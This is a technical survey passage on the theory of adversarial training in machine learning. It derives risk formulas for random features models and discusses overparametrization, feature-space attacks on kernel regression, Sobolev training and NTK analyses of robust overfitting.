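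Equal training losses don't by themselves imply equal risks. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) points out that if the loss is nearly flat in some directions, a small change in the data can move the minimizer far while barely changing the minimum. The penalty with ζ > 0 prevents this by adding curvature in every direction. The proof then adds small multiples of ‖θ‖² and ‖½Wᵀθ − β‖² to the loss. If the minima of the two models agree for every choice of these multiples, the clean errors at their minimizers must agree too.

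Hu and Lu's theorem did not cover this case directly. It establishes the equivalence of training and test errors without attacks, and *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) calls it central to the area. The theorem assumes an odd activation with three bounded derivatives, but ReLU is neither odd nor smooth. The attack also adds the slope term to the loss. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) had suggested looking for an adversarial version of the equivalence and then applying the min-max theorem used in the last step.

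### From a random matrix to five numbers

In the equivalent model, the labels and features are jointly Gaussian, so each label is the sum of the best linear prediction from the features, θ_0·f, and an independent Gaussian error. The variance of this error, E_0, is the lowest clean error possible at that width. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the features and z = Σ^(1/2)(θ − θ_0) the rescaled difference between the weights and the best weights. The training residuals are the independent errors minus Gz, where G is an n-by-N matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers. Introducing one dual variable u_i per training example turns training into a min-max problem in which G appears only in the term uᵀGz.

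Gordon's min-max theorem compares this problem with a simpler one that replaces uᵀGz by

‖z‖ g·u + ‖u‖ h·z,

where g and h are independent Gaussian vectors. The nN random numbers in G give way to n + N. As *Random Features Model with General Convex Regularization* (2022) states it, the original problem also carries an extra term g_0‖u‖‖z‖ with one more Gaussian number g_0, so that both expressions have variance 2‖u‖²‖z‖² at every fixed u and z. Gordon's theorem gives a bound in one direction only. The convex Gaussian min-max theorem adds the other direction when the problem is convex in the minimizing variables and concave in the maximizing ones, as it is here. Both problems then have the same limiting value, and the solution of the simple one gives the length of z for the original.

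The simpler problem depends on the direction of u only through inner products with known vectors, so the best direction is explicit and only the length of u remains. The same holds for z, except that the slope ‖Jθ‖ links z to the training residuals. Hassani and Javanmard separate the two with another dual vector, whose rescaled length becomes a third number. The last two come from the identity

‖v‖ = min_{t > 0} (‖v‖²/(2t) + t/2),

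which turns awkward lengths into squares. The remaining matrices, Σ and J², are both combinations of WWᵀ and the identity in the limit. The formula therefore needs only the eigenvalues of WWᵀ, which follow the Marchenko–Pastur law of random matrix theory.

This step extends the linear regression analysis of Javanmard and colleagues, which is the case where the features are uncorrelated and J is the identity. The number of scalars varies by problem. For adversarially trained linear classifiers with a diagonal input covariance, *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2020) derives a min-max problem over eight scalars.

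### The formula

Let c = μ2²/μ1² = 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.363, the same number that acts as the built-in ridge penalty of the ReLU kernel. With unlimited data and no attack, a model of width N = ψ1d explains a share

p = ½[1 + ψ1 + c − √((1 + ψ1 + c)² − 4ψ1)]

of the target's variance, so E_0 = τ² + 1 − p. The share p is 0.55 at N = d, 0.86 at N = 3d and 0.96 at N = 10d.

The five scalars are α, τ_g, b, γ and τ_q. (The theorem uses β for b and σ² for E_0.) Write s² = α² + E_0 and ρ = τ_g/b. The theorem minimizes over α and τ_g, and maximizes over b, γ and τ_q, the function

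p·τ_q/(2α) − ατ_q/2 + ψ2·b·τ_g/2 + s²/(2(1 + ρ)) + A − B.

The term A describes the attack's effect on the training residuals. Let a = γ(1 + ρ)/(εs). If a > √(2/π), then

A = s²/(2ρ(1 + ρ)) · (erf(ν/√2) − aν),

where erf is the Gaussian error function and ν is the unique solution of

a = ν/ρ + ν·erf(ν/√2) + √(2/π)·exp(−ν²/2).

Otherwise A and ν are both zero, and so is the trained function. The term B contains the random first layer. With k = τ_q/α, it is 1/k times the largest value, over 0 ≤ λ < 1, of

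(λψ1/2)·[k² + b² + (k²(1 − 2λ/π) + (2/π)(1 − λ)b²)·T(2λ/π − 1)] − λγ²/(2(1 − λ)),

where T is the Stieltjes transform of the Marchenko–Pastur law:

T(x) = (1 − ψ1 − x − √((1 − ψ1 − x)² − 4ψ1x))/(−2ψ1x).

Once the optimization is solved, s² is the clean error and sν/ρ equals ε‖Jθ‖, the amount by which the attack enlarges a typical error. The adversarial risk therefore converges to

s²·[1 + 2√(2/π)·(ν/ρ) + (ν/ρ)²].

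ν also determines how many labels the model fits exactly. If the model trained without an example would miss its label by less than sν, then including that example in training brings its residual to zero. The share of such examples is erf(ν/√2).

### What the five scalars control

Each scalar's meaning follows from the optimality conditions. The last column gives the solution for N = n = 3d, τ² = 0.5 and ε = 0.5.

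| Scalar | Meaning at the solution | Example |
|---|---|---|
| α | Root mean square difference between the trained model's predictions and the best ones possible at this width | 0.62 |
| τ_g | Typical change in an example's residual when training includes it, divided by √ψ2 | 0.29 |
| b | Typical force with which one example pulls on the fit, divided by √ψ2 | 0.53 |
| γ | ε times the mean worst-case training error, which sets the strength of the slope penalty | 0.42 |
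| τ_q | α times the curvature of the data-fitting part of the loss | 0.55 |

In this example E_0 is 0.64 and α² is 0.38, so the clean error s² is about 1.03. The error of ordinary least squares would diverge here, because N = n is its interpolation threshold. The solution has ν ≈ 0.26 and ρ ≈ 0.55, which gives ‖Jθ‖ ≈ 0.95 and an adversarial risk of about 2.03. On the training set, the mean squared error under attack is about 0.86, and the model fits about 20 percent of the labels exactly. Adversarial training has overfitted, since the zero function has a lower adversarial risk, 1.5. The formula is mainly useful for calculating how this overfitting changes with width.

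The same solution gives the risk at other test radii, because training fixes s and ‖Jθ‖, and the risk formula for given weights applies with any fixed ε at test time. At a test radius of 0.25, the example model's risk is about 1.47.

### Solving it numerically

Evaluating the objective at given values of the five scalars takes two one-dimensional searches. Bisection finds ν, because the right-hand side of its equation increases with ν, and a line search finds the best λ between 0 and 1. An outer loop minimizes the objective over α and τ_g and maximizes it over the other three scalars. The objective is convex in the first pair and concave in the rest, so the procedure can't get stuck at a false optimum. The theorem also guarantees that α and the ratio τ_g/b are unique. Alternatively, one can set the derivatives to zero and iterate the resulting equations.

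The formula divides by ε, so ε can't be set to exactly 0. Hassani and Javanmard use a very small ε and recover the double descent curve that Mei and Montanari had calculated for ordinary training.

### Which assumptions each step needs

The ReLU matters less than the length of the first step suggests. For an activation with bounded second derivative, the error of the linear approximation is at most a constant times

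max_j |θ_j| · ‖Wδ‖²,

which is of order √(log d/d) and so smaller than for ReLU. The coefficients would change, with J² becoming approximately μ1²WWᵀ plus (E[σ′²] − μ1²) times the identity, and someone would have to check the equivalence proof for the new activation. The theorem itself covers only the shifted ReLU.

The formula requires a fixed attack radius. If the radius were a fixed fraction of the input's length, the share of neurons that switch would not vanish as d grows. For example, a perturbation 10 percent as long as the input, in a direction unrelated to the weights, switches about 3 percent of the neurons in any dimension, so the error of the linear approximation doesn't vanish either. The formula therefore can't be used to answer questions about robustness in the fixed-fraction sense that Bombari and colleagues use.

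The Euclidean norm simplifies the derivation in two ways. It makes the attack's effect the square root of a quadratic form in θ, which the second step needs. It is also unchanged by rotation, as are the distributions of the inputs and first-layer weights, so the risk doesn't depend on the direction of β. If the attacker could instead change each coordinate by a bounded amount, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries would replace its Euclidean length, and neither simplification would hold.

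The derivation uses the squared loss mainly at the end, where explicit calculations with squares give the terms of the final objective. The first two steps would need few changes for any other loss that increases with the size of the error, because the attacker's best move would be the same.

The linear target makes the label and the equivalent features jointly Gaussian. In the proportional limit, a nonlinear component of the target should act like extra label noise, as it does in ordinary training, but this noise need not be Gaussian, and the mean absolute residual in the loss depends on the noise's distribution. The formula also requires isotropic inputs and is restricted to the proportional limit. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* studies a quadratic scaling regime where the nonlinear features no longer behave like their Gaussian counterparts, even without an attacker.

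Later papers extend the exact high-dimensional analysis of adversarial training. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) derives asymptotics and generalization bounds, focusing on the choice of regularizer. *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) also studies Euclidean attacks, but it follows stochastic gradient descent during training, whereas the five-scalar formula describes only the minimizer of the loss.

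## What more width does after adversarial training

After adversarial training, making a random features model wider often raises its error under attack (its adversarial risk), even though an extremely wide model can have the lowest test error of any width after ordinary training. Hassani and Javanmard call this the curse of overparametrization. Their formula for the adversarial risk applies to Gaussian inputs of length about √d, a linear target with weights of length 1, label noise of variance τ², a fixed attack radius ε and the proportional limit. In this setting, always predicting zero gives an adversarial risk of 1 + τ².

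### The predicted curves

In their main plots, Hassani and Javanmard fix n/d = 3 and vary the width N.

- Without label noise and for ε up to 0.5, the best width is finite and larger than n. Beyond it, the risk rises.
- With τ² = 0.5, they see the same pattern only for ε up to 0.05.
- For ε of 1 or more, the risk climbs above 1 + τ², peaks and then falls, but it stays above 1 + τ² at every noise level they plot.

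Without an attack, the peak is at N = n. As ε grows, it moves to larger widths. Simulations with d = 100 and n = 300 match the curves even at ε = 1 and ε = 2.

Extra width looks worse when there is more data per dimension. One plot shows the risk rising over the whole range of widths for ε = 0.1 and n/d of 100 or 1,000. When n = 100d, a width of 0.1n is already 10d, which is enough to explain 96 percent of the linear target, so further width mostly adds room for memorization.

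Under a strong attack, a narrow model has the same risk as the zero function because training returns the zero function. For τ² = 0.5 and n = 3d, training returns a nonzero model only when the width exceeds about 0.5n at ε = 1 and about 4.8n at ε = 2. The risk can't start to rise below that width, which helps explain why the peak moves to larger widths.

### Fit, slope and memorization

The risk depends on the clean test error s² and the gradient length ‖Jθ‖, and width affects each differently. The table shows values computed from the formula for n = 3d, τ² = 0.5 and ε = 0.5. "Target recovered" is the component of the model's linear part along the true weights, which is 1 for a perfect model.

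| Width N | Target recovered | Clean test error | Gradient length | Attacked error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n/3 | 0.22 | 1.20 | 0.47 | 1.67 |
| n | 0.53 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 2.03 |
| 3n | 0.50 | 1.14 | 1.07 | 2.34 |
| 10n | 0.22 | 1.24 | 0.61 | 1.88 |
| 100n | 0.03 | 1.46 | 0.20 | 1.67 |
| Limit of large N/n | 0 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |

Up to N = n, extra width helps the model recover the target, but the gradient doubles in length. The gradient grows because adversarial training's built-in slope penalty weakens as the training residuals shrink. The penalty's strength falls from about 1.05 at N = n/3 to 0.44 at N = n and 0.25 at N = 3n, where the model fits about 90 percent of the noisy labels exactly.

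Beyond the peak, the gradient shrinks again, but so does the part of the target that the model has learned. To see why, split the model's output into a linear part b·x and the nonlinear remainder, which behaves like independent noise features. A very wide model can use the remainder to fit whatever b·x leaves over. Doing so adds only about

(n/(0.363N)) · mean (y_i − b·x_i)²

to the squared gradient length, and this cost vanishes as N/n grows. The linear part adds ‖b‖² at any width. Once the model fits every label, adversarial training minimizes the sum of the two costs, so b is the ridge regression solution with penalty

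λ = 0.363·N/n

per training example. The penalty grows with the width, and b shrinks towards zero. Ordinary training instead minimizes the length of the output weights, so at large width its penalty stays at the ReLU kernel's built-in value, λ = 0.363·d/n.

A very wide, adversarially trained model thus fits each label with a bump around its training input and predicts almost zero elsewhere. The bumps are much wider than a fixed attack radius, so attacks on the training inputs hardly change the output. The training loss goes to zero even under attack, while the risk on new inputs tends to 1 + τ² for every ε > 0.

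This also explains why a finite width is best even when the attack is very weak. As ε shrinks to zero, adversarial training selects the exact fit with the smallest gradient, while ordinary training selects the one with the smallest output weights. Hassani and Javanmard identify their curve for ε close to zero with the ordinary double descent curve, which is lowest at infinite width, but the two hardly differ near N = n and differ substantially at N = 10n. At N = 2n and τ² = 0.5, the clean error is 1.36 in the limit of small ε and 1.33 for ordinary training. At N = 10n, the errors are 1.24 and 0.76.

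### Whether a tuned penalty removes the curse

Hassani and Javanmard's curves are for training without a ridge penalty. A natural comparison is ordinary training with a ridge penalty on the output weights, where the penalty is chosen to minimize the risk under attack. The same Gaussian equivalent model gives the risk of ordinary training with this penalty. These values are for n = 3d and ε = 0.5.

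| Training | No noise, N = n | No noise, very wide | τ² = 0.5, N = n | τ² = 0.5, very wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, no penalty | 0.94 | 1.00 | 2.03 | 1.50 |
| Ordinary, best ridge penalty | 0.76 | 0.33 | 1.46 | 1.30 |
| Zero function | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

With the tuned penalty, the very wide model does better than the model with N = n, both with and without noise. It also does better than adversarial training at any width. Without noise, unpenalized adversarial training does best near N = 3n, where its risk is about 0.92, nearly three times the 0.33 of an ordinary wide model. The ordinary wide model needs no explicit penalty because the ReLU kernel's built-in penalty is stronger than ideal for noiseless labels.

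Extra width therefore hurts here because it is combined with an objective that rewards memorization and doesn't penalize the output weights. Adversarial training with both the penalty and the training radius tuned would do at least as well as the second row, since the radius could be set to zero.

A ridge penalty helps little against the strongest attacks. At ε = 1, τ² = 0.5 and n = 3d, no penalty makes the very wide model better than the zero function. Without noise, the best penalty lowers the risk only from 1.00 to 0.98. The risk in these cases is high partly because of the convention that the label stays fixed while the input moves.

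Vilucchio and colleagues studied classification, tuning both the ridge penalty and the training radius. Their classifier takes as input p noisy linear features of d hidden variables, much like the Gaussian equivalent of random features. They describe the robust error as roughly constant at large p/n, with at most a mild increase, although they write in a figure caption that it increases. In either case, extra parameters do not sharply increase the robust error of the tuned classifier. Two-layer ReLU networks trained on the same data showed the same qualitative trends.

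This test is milder than an attack on a real random features model, because the attacker here perturbs the hidden variables and can't exploit the noise in the features.

The effect of a nonlinear target is harder to determine, because Hassani and Javanmard's theorem covers only linear ones. In the proportional limit, a nonlinear component should act mainly as extra label noise, which would make extra width less attractive, as raising τ² from 0 to 0.5 does in their plots. With far more data, width would also help the model learn the nonlinear part. For Dohmatob and Bietti's quadratic target, with unlimited data and ordinary training, the adversarial risk at ε = 0.1 fell steadily as the width grew. So the claim that width hurts is established for linear targets and unpenalized training, but it may well not extend to nonlinear targets with plentiful data.

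### Adversarially trained linear regression

In linear regression, the number of parameters is the input dimension d, so adding parameters also adds input coordinates. Javanmard and colleagues derived the exact clean and adversarial risks of adversarially trained linear regression for isotropic Gaussian inputs and attacks of fixed Euclidean radius ε. In their plots of clean risk against d/n, with signal and noise variance both equal to 1, double descent still occurs after adversarial training. The peak stays near d = n for small ε and moves to larger d/n for larger ε, as it does for random features. The clean risk is lowest when there are fewer parameters than examples.

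Adversarial training can also lower the clean risk. When d is larger than n, the clean risk falls as ε increases from zero to moderate values, and it falls fastest when d is close to n. At n = 10d, it stays almost flat at first and then rises. A ridge penalty would have a similar effect, since it helps most where label noise inflates the weights and mainly removes signal when data is plentiful.

As n/d goes to infinity, adversarial training with a suitable training radius attains the best possible trade-off between clean and adversarial risk. This radius may have to differ from the test-time attack radius, so it is a tuning parameter.

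A linear model also lacks the wide random features model's cheap way to memorize, because its gradient is simply its weight vector θ. The exact fit with the smallest gradient is therefore the minimum-norm interpolator that ordinary training finds. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) connects adversarial training to both parameter shrinkage and minimum-norm interpolation. The condition for the second case is short. Write the minimum-norm interpolator as θ = Σ_i α_i x_i. It minimizes the adversarial training loss exactly when

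ε·n·|α_i| ≤ ‖θ‖ for every training example i.

For any fixed dataset that a linear model can fit exactly, a small enough radius satisfies this condition, and adversarial training then returns the same model as ordinary training. With a larger radius, the model no longer exactly fits the examples that influence its weights most, and the weights shrink.

*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) studies stochastic gradient descent in which every step uses a fresh example. For adversarial least squares with Gaussian inputs, the risk evolves, up to constant factors, like that of ordinary least squares with a ridge penalty and learning rate that adapt during training. If training converges, it converges to the solution of a ridge regression problem. The built-in penalty can't fade through memorization, because the residuals always come from new data.

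### Linear classification

For classification, *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* considers two Gaussian classes centered at μ and −μ. The attack radius is a fixed fraction ε₀ of ‖μ‖. For Euclidean attacks and isotropic inputs, the two accuracies of a linear classifier are

clean accuracy = Φ(m‖μ‖) and robust accuracy = Φ((m − ε₀)‖μ‖),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and m is the cosine of the angle between θ and μ. Both depend on the classifier only through m. If ‖μ‖ = 1 and ε₀ = 0.5, a drop in m from 0.8 to 0.5 lowers the clean accuracy from 79 to 69 percent and the robust accuracy from 62 to 50 percent.

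In the paper's plots, clean accuracy falls steadily as d/n grows, so by these formulas robust accuracy must fall too. This agrees with the linear regression result that having more parameters than examples doesn't help, but the plots don't show the familiar double descent peak. According to the paper, double descent can appear in classification when the learner has access to only some of the relevant input coordinates.

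The effect of adversarial training depends on whether n/d is below or above a threshold. Below it, some linear classifier separates the training data even under attack, and Euclidean adversarial training doesn't change clean accuracy. The attack reduces every example's margin by the same ε‖θ‖, so the direction with the largest minimum margin stays the same. Above the threshold, adversarial training improves clean accuracy. For ‖μ‖ = 1, the paper's formula gives a threshold of about n/d = 3.7 without an attack and 1.5 with ε₀ = 0.5.

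Training against attacks that change each coordinate by a bounded amount instead lowers clean accuracy in the separable case. In the nonseparable case, clean accuracy first rises and then falls as the training radius grows. Whether adversarial training lowers clean accuracy therefore depends on the attack's norm as well as n/d.

The structure of the inputs also matters. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) divides the input coordinates into blocks that differ in variance, relevance to the label and exposure to attack. With a single block and plentiful data, all forms of adversarial training perform the same, since shrinking a classifier's weights doesn't change its decisions. With several blocks, training can shift weight from easily attacked coordinates to safer ones. Tanner and colleagues find that the learner can defend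 some directions without losing accuracy, but that more robustness in others reduces accuracy.

### Matching the penalty to the attack

An attack's effect on a linear score depends on the dual norm of the weights, which suggests penalizing that norm during training. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* compares penalties in adversarially trained linear classification, for isotropic Gaussian inputs in the proportional limit. It finds that penalizing the dual norm can substantially improve both robustness and accuracy compared with other penalties. When data are scarce, the choice of penalty matters more as the attack grows.

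This advice doesn't transfer directly to random features. For a Euclidean attack on the input, the gradient length ‖Jθ‖ plays the role of the dual norm. But a very wide model can memorize every label with almost no gradient, so adding a penalty on ‖Jθ‖² would still push its linear part to zero. A ridge penalty on the output weights works better if it grows in proportion to N, because memorization then incurs a substantial penalty at any width. Matching the penalty to the attack helps only if the matched norm also limits how much the model can memorize.

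### Why the law of robustness doesn't conflict

The exact risk curves often show risk increasing with width, even though the law of robustness appears to favor wider models. For inputs of length √d, the law's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of a noisy fit scales as √(n/N), so more parameters make a smoother fit possible.

Adversarially trained random features make use of this possibility. When N is much larger than n, their typical gradient length is about

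1.66·√((1 + τ²)·n/N),

which falls at the law's rate. For τ² = 0.5 and N = 100n, this is about 0.20. An ordinary ReLU model trained without a penalty on the same data (n = 3d) has a typical gradient length near 0.95 however wide it is. Width and adversarial training together do produce a smooth fit to noisy labels, but at N = 100n that fit recovers only 3 percent of the target. The law compares models that fit the noise, and adversarial risk on new inputs gives no credit for fitting it.

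Hassani and Javanmard make a related argument about scaling. For inputs spread evenly over the unit sphere, they consider only attacks of order 1/√d, because much larger attacks defeat every classifier. At that scale, under the law, a model can fit the data smoothly only if N/n stays above some positive constant, and their formula covers this regime. They see no clear reason for an exact fit to help there, because a model with fewer parameters can miss some labels and still have a small Lipschitz constant.

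In the worked example, the adversarially trained model at N = n/3 has a training error of 0.92, well above the noise variance of 0.5, so the law sets no lower limit on its slope. The very wide model with the best ridge penalty has a training error of about 0.47, barely below the noise variance, and a gradient length of only 0.52.

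## Adversarial training of kernels and lazy networks

An adversarially trained random features model, if very wide, can fit every noisy label with almost no penalty, because the attack penalizes only the model's gradient at the training inputs. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) lets the attacker perturb the kernel's feature vector instead of the input. This penalizes the norm of the whole function, which grows as the function memorizes more labels.

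### Perturbing the features

A kernel is an inner product of feature vectors, K(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩, where φ(x) may have infinitely many entries. Functions in the kernel's space are linear in these features, f(x) = ⟨f, φ(x)⟩, and ‖f‖ is the length of the coefficient vector. If the attacker adds a vector v of length at most δ to φ(x), the error r = y − f(x) becomes

r − ⟨f, v⟩.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the inner product is at most δ‖f‖ in absolute value. The attacker reaches this limit with v = ±δf/‖f‖, choosing the sign that makes the error larger. The worst squared loss is therefore

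(|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)².

Hassani and Javanmard's training loss has the same form as the feature-space formula, with the gradient length in place of the norm. It holds only in the proportional limit, while the feature-space formula is exact in any dimension. Both problems are convex in the model, but finding the worst input perturbation is generally intractable for a nonlinear kernel.

An extreme case shows how the norm limits memorization. Suppose the kernel is so narrow that different training inputs have zero similarity and each has similarity 1 with itself, and let the labels be ±1. A function whose output at each training input is a fraction c of the label has norm c√n, so its worst-case loss is (1 − c + cδ√n)². The best c is 1 when δ < 1/√n, so the model memorizes every label, but it drops to 0 once δ exceeds 1/√n. With 10,000 examples, this threshold is 0.01.

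### Repeated ridge regression

To minimize the average worst loss, Ribeiro and colleagues use the identity

(a + b)² = min over 0 < η < 1 of [a²/η + b²/(1 − η)],

whose minimum is at η = a/(a + b). (The paper prints the reciprocal.) They apply it to each example with a = |r_i| and b = δ‖f‖. For fixed values of η, the problem is kernel ridge regression with weighted examples. The algorithm alternates between solving it and updating the weights and the penalty:

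w_i = 1 + δ‖f‖/|r_i| and λ = δ² + δ·mean|r|/‖f‖.

Examples with small residuals get large weights, which can push those residuals to zero. A small added constant prevents division by zero and guarantees convergence. Each round takes on the order of n³ operations, and a few rounds are usually enough. The method extends to several kernels by replacing ‖f‖ with the sum of the norms of each kernel's function.

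### Why δ need not depend on the noise level

The best ridge penalty depends on the size of the noise relative to the target. Let R be the kernel norm of the target g, and let τ be the standard deviation of the noise. Let G be the maximum of (1/n) Σᵢ f(xᵢ)εᵢ/τ over functions f of kernel norm 1, where εᵢ is the noise on training example i. If the training loss is averaged over the examples, a good ridge penalty is of order Gτ/R. When K(x, x) = 1, G is typically about 1/√n.

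Adversarial training produces such a penalty by itself. If the fit is good, the mean absolute residual is about 0.8τ and ‖f‖ is about R, so the second term of λ is about 0.8δτ/R. Setting δ to a multiple of 1/√n gives the right order without knowing τ or R.

When the labels are pure noise, adversarial training returns exactly f = 0 if δ is at least G divided by the mean absolute value of the rescaled noise. This threshold follows from expanding the loss around f = 0 and doesn't depend on τ. For Gaussian noise, it is about 1.25G. Ridge regression with any finite penalty would still fit some of the noise.

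Ribeiro and colleagues bound the average squared difference between the fitted function and g at the training inputs. For δ proportional to 1/√n, the bound is of order τR/√n, plus a smaller term of order R²/n. Ridge regression can also reach the order τR/√n if the user knows τ/R. Without that knowledge, a penalty of 1/√n gives a bound of order (τ² + R²)/√n, which is about ten times larger when τ = 0.1R. The constants offset much of adversarial training's advantage. At δ = λ = G, the leading terms are 32τRG for adversarial training and 2(τ + R)²G for ridge regression, so the adversarial bound is smaller only if τ is below about 7 percent of R or above about 14 times R.

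The theorem also lacks a lower limit on δ. For a zero target, it implies zero error at every δ, even though training fits some of the noise when δ is below 1.25G. For Gaussian noise and δ equal to a few times G, a corrected version of the argument still gives the order τR/√n + R²/n, so the recommended choice of δ is still justified. A second bound gives faster rates for small δ, such as τ²d/n for a linear kernel. The paper extends this bound informally to Matérn kernels, a family with adjustable smoothness. This extension can't hold for arbitrarily small δ, because the model then interpolates and its error at the training inputs equals the noise.

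### From feature space to input space

Robustness in feature space implies robustness to every input perturbation that moves the feature vector by at most δ. The squared distance between two feature vectors is

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖² = K(x, x) + K(x′, x′) − 2K(x, x′).

For the Gaussian kernel exp(−a‖x − x′‖²), this equals 2 − 2exp(−a‖x − x′‖²). The feature-space loss is therefore an upper bound on the loss under any input attack of radius at most

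√(log(2/(2 − δ²))/a) ≈ δ/√(2a).

Ribeiro and colleagues' table has δ instead of δ² because their derivation omits the square on the distance. With a = 1 and δ = 0.01, the guarantee covers a radius of about 0.007, whereas their formula gives 0.07.

Rougher kernels give weaker guarantees. For the exponential kernel exp(−a‖x − x′‖), the covered radius is only about δ²/(2a), or 0.00005 in the same example. The ReLU NTK studied by Hou and colleagues has the same function space as the exponential kernel, so its covered radius also shrinks like δ².

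The guarantee can be very loose, because the feature attacker may choose feature vectors that no input produces. If f is a sum of 100 identical Gaussian bumps with centers far apart, its norm is ten times that of a single bump, but its steepest slope is essentially unchanged. A function with a large norm can therefore be robust to input attacks.

### Experiments with feature perturbations

On clean data, Ribeiro and colleagues compared adversarial training at the default δ ∝ 1/√n with ridge regression with a cross-validated penalty. For a smooth target and two Matérn kernels, the test error of adversarial training fell like n^(−0.92) and n^(−1.06), close to ridge regression's n^(−1.02) and n^(−1.07). For a non-smooth target, it fell like n^(−0.67) and n^(−0.45), more slowly than ridge regression's n^(−0.73) for both kernels. On several standard regression datasets, adversarial training with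 the default δ did as well as ridge regression or better.

They also attacked models that predict the age of abalone, a shellfish, from eight measurements. The table shows test R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the mean.

| Training | No attack | Attack of length up to 0.1 | Each input changed by up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, cross-validated | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
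| Feature attack, δ ∝ 1/√n | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature attack, δ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature attack, δ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input attack, Euclidean | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Input attack, per coordinate | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

Training against feature attacks made the model much more robust, and with the default δ it cost no clean accuracy. Surprisingly, training directly against input attacks barely improved on ridge regression. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the feature-space problem is easier to optimize. This seems likely, because an exact solution of the input-space problem would have the lowest attacked training error of all functions in the kernel's space. The comparison therefore says more about the optimizer, which ran for 300 epochs, than about the two objectives. (The paper's text gives a radius of 0.05 for input-space training, while its table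 gives 0.1.)

### Fitting gradients as well as values

Adversarial training penalizes steep functions but doesn't specify what the model's slope should be. In some scientific problems, the target's gradient is known from measurements or computation. Sobolev training adds the mismatch between the model's gradient and the target's to the training loss. *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (Fisher, Li and colleagues, 2025) calculates how this affects random features models in the proportional limit.

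The targets depend on the input through a single direction. Each training example supplies a value and the gradient's components along k random directions, where k stays fixed as d grows. The calculation uses the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and its predictions match simulations with d = 100. The errors remain random even in the limit because they depend on how well the k directions align with the target's direction.

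The errors in values and gradients both show double descent, but gradient data move the interpolation threshold. With k = 1, an exact fit must satisfy 2n equations instead of n, so the threshold should be near N = 2n. Whether gradient data help therefore depends on the width. In a noiseless example with ReLU features, n/d = 2.345 and k = 1, most of the benefit came when the model had fewer parameters than examples. For very wide models, gradient data improved the predicted gradients only slightly and made the predicted values worse.

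Fisher and colleagues also identify conditions under which gradient data improve the predicted gradients at every width. They find that Sobolev training can't predict values better than ordinary training when the model is highly overparameterized. In some settings, the best model interpolates both the noisy values and the noisy gradients.

None of this measures robustness to attacks, because the gradient error covers only the k directions used in training, while an attacker can exploit the gradient in all d dimensions.

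### Convergence and capacity in lazy networks

Early theory on adversarial training of lazy networks focused on whether it reaches a low training loss. This isn't obvious, because the attack changes as the weights change, and a heuristic attack may jump between perturbations.

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, proved that adversarial training converges for deep ReLU networks with inputs of length 1. After each gradient step, their algorithm projects the weights back so that every layer stays within R/√m of its initial value, where m is the width. For H trained layers and a desired accuracy a, the width must be at least order R⁹H¹⁶/a⁷ and at least order d². After about R²H²/a² steps, the training loss under the chosen attack has come within accuracy a of the lowest worst-case loss in that neighborhood. The proof relies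 on the network being nearly linear in its weights there, and treats the loss at each step as a new one chosen by an adversary.

The formula requires a very large width, about five billion neurons (ignoring constants) with one trained layer, R = 2 and a = 0.1. The guarantee also covers only the attack used in training, so training against a weak attack doesn't guarantee robustness to stronger ones.

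Gao and colleagues then showed that the neighborhood contains a network with low worst-case training loss, provided that the perturbation regions of points with different labels don't overlap. The required network size can grow exponentially with d. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) later proved convergence for ReLU networks without the projection step.

These results are consistent with Wang and colleagues' proof that no network close to its initial weights is robust. In their existence argument, Gao and colleagues use paired neurons that cancel at initialization, which Wang and colleagues exclude, and they allow R to grow with the dimension. Their argument also covers only the training inputs, so it doesn't guarantee robustness on new data.

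Their capacity result doesn't depend on lazy training. It uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. Any class that can robustly fit every set of n suitably separated examples has a VC dimension of at least order nd. Some networks can fit n examples exactly, but not necessarily robustly, with only order n parameters and a VC dimension of at most order n log n. For 10,000 images of 784 pixels, nd is 7.8 million and n log n is about 92,000. The universal law of robustness also involves nd, but as a number of parameters, and it requires noisy labels.

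### Why long adversarial training can lose robustness

In deep networks, robustness on new data often improves early in adversarial training and then declines, a pattern researchers call robust overfitting. *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* (Fu and Wang, 2023) offers an explanation based on the NTK, and a journal version followed in 2025.

They replace the usual attack of limited radius with gradient ascent on the input. For example i, the attacker runs for a fixed search time S at learning rate η_i, and a higher rate gives a stronger attack. Their linearized model freezes the network's input gradient at its initial value. Let κ_i be the squared length of that gradient at x_i. With squared loss, the residual u between prediction and label changes during the search at the rate

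du/ds = η_i κ_i u,

so the attack multiplies the clean residual by

m_i = exp(κ_i η_i S).

If κ_i η_i S = 1, the residual grows by a factor of 2.7.

In this model, the attack affects training only through these multipliers. Let Θ be the NTK matrix of the training inputs, M the diagonal matrix of the m_i, and r the vector of clean residuals. Training then follows

dr/dt = −ΘMr.

Ordinary training has the same equation without M. A larger multiplier makes an example count as if it had been trained for longer, so after time t its effective training time is

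T_i = ∫ m_i dt.

Fu and Wang's solution is r(t) = exp(−ΘT) r(0), where T is the diagonal matrix of effective times. They identify T with the robustness gained from adversarial training. (The formula is exact if the ratios between the multipliers stay constant. If they change, the matrices at different times generally don't commute, and the solution has no such simple form.)

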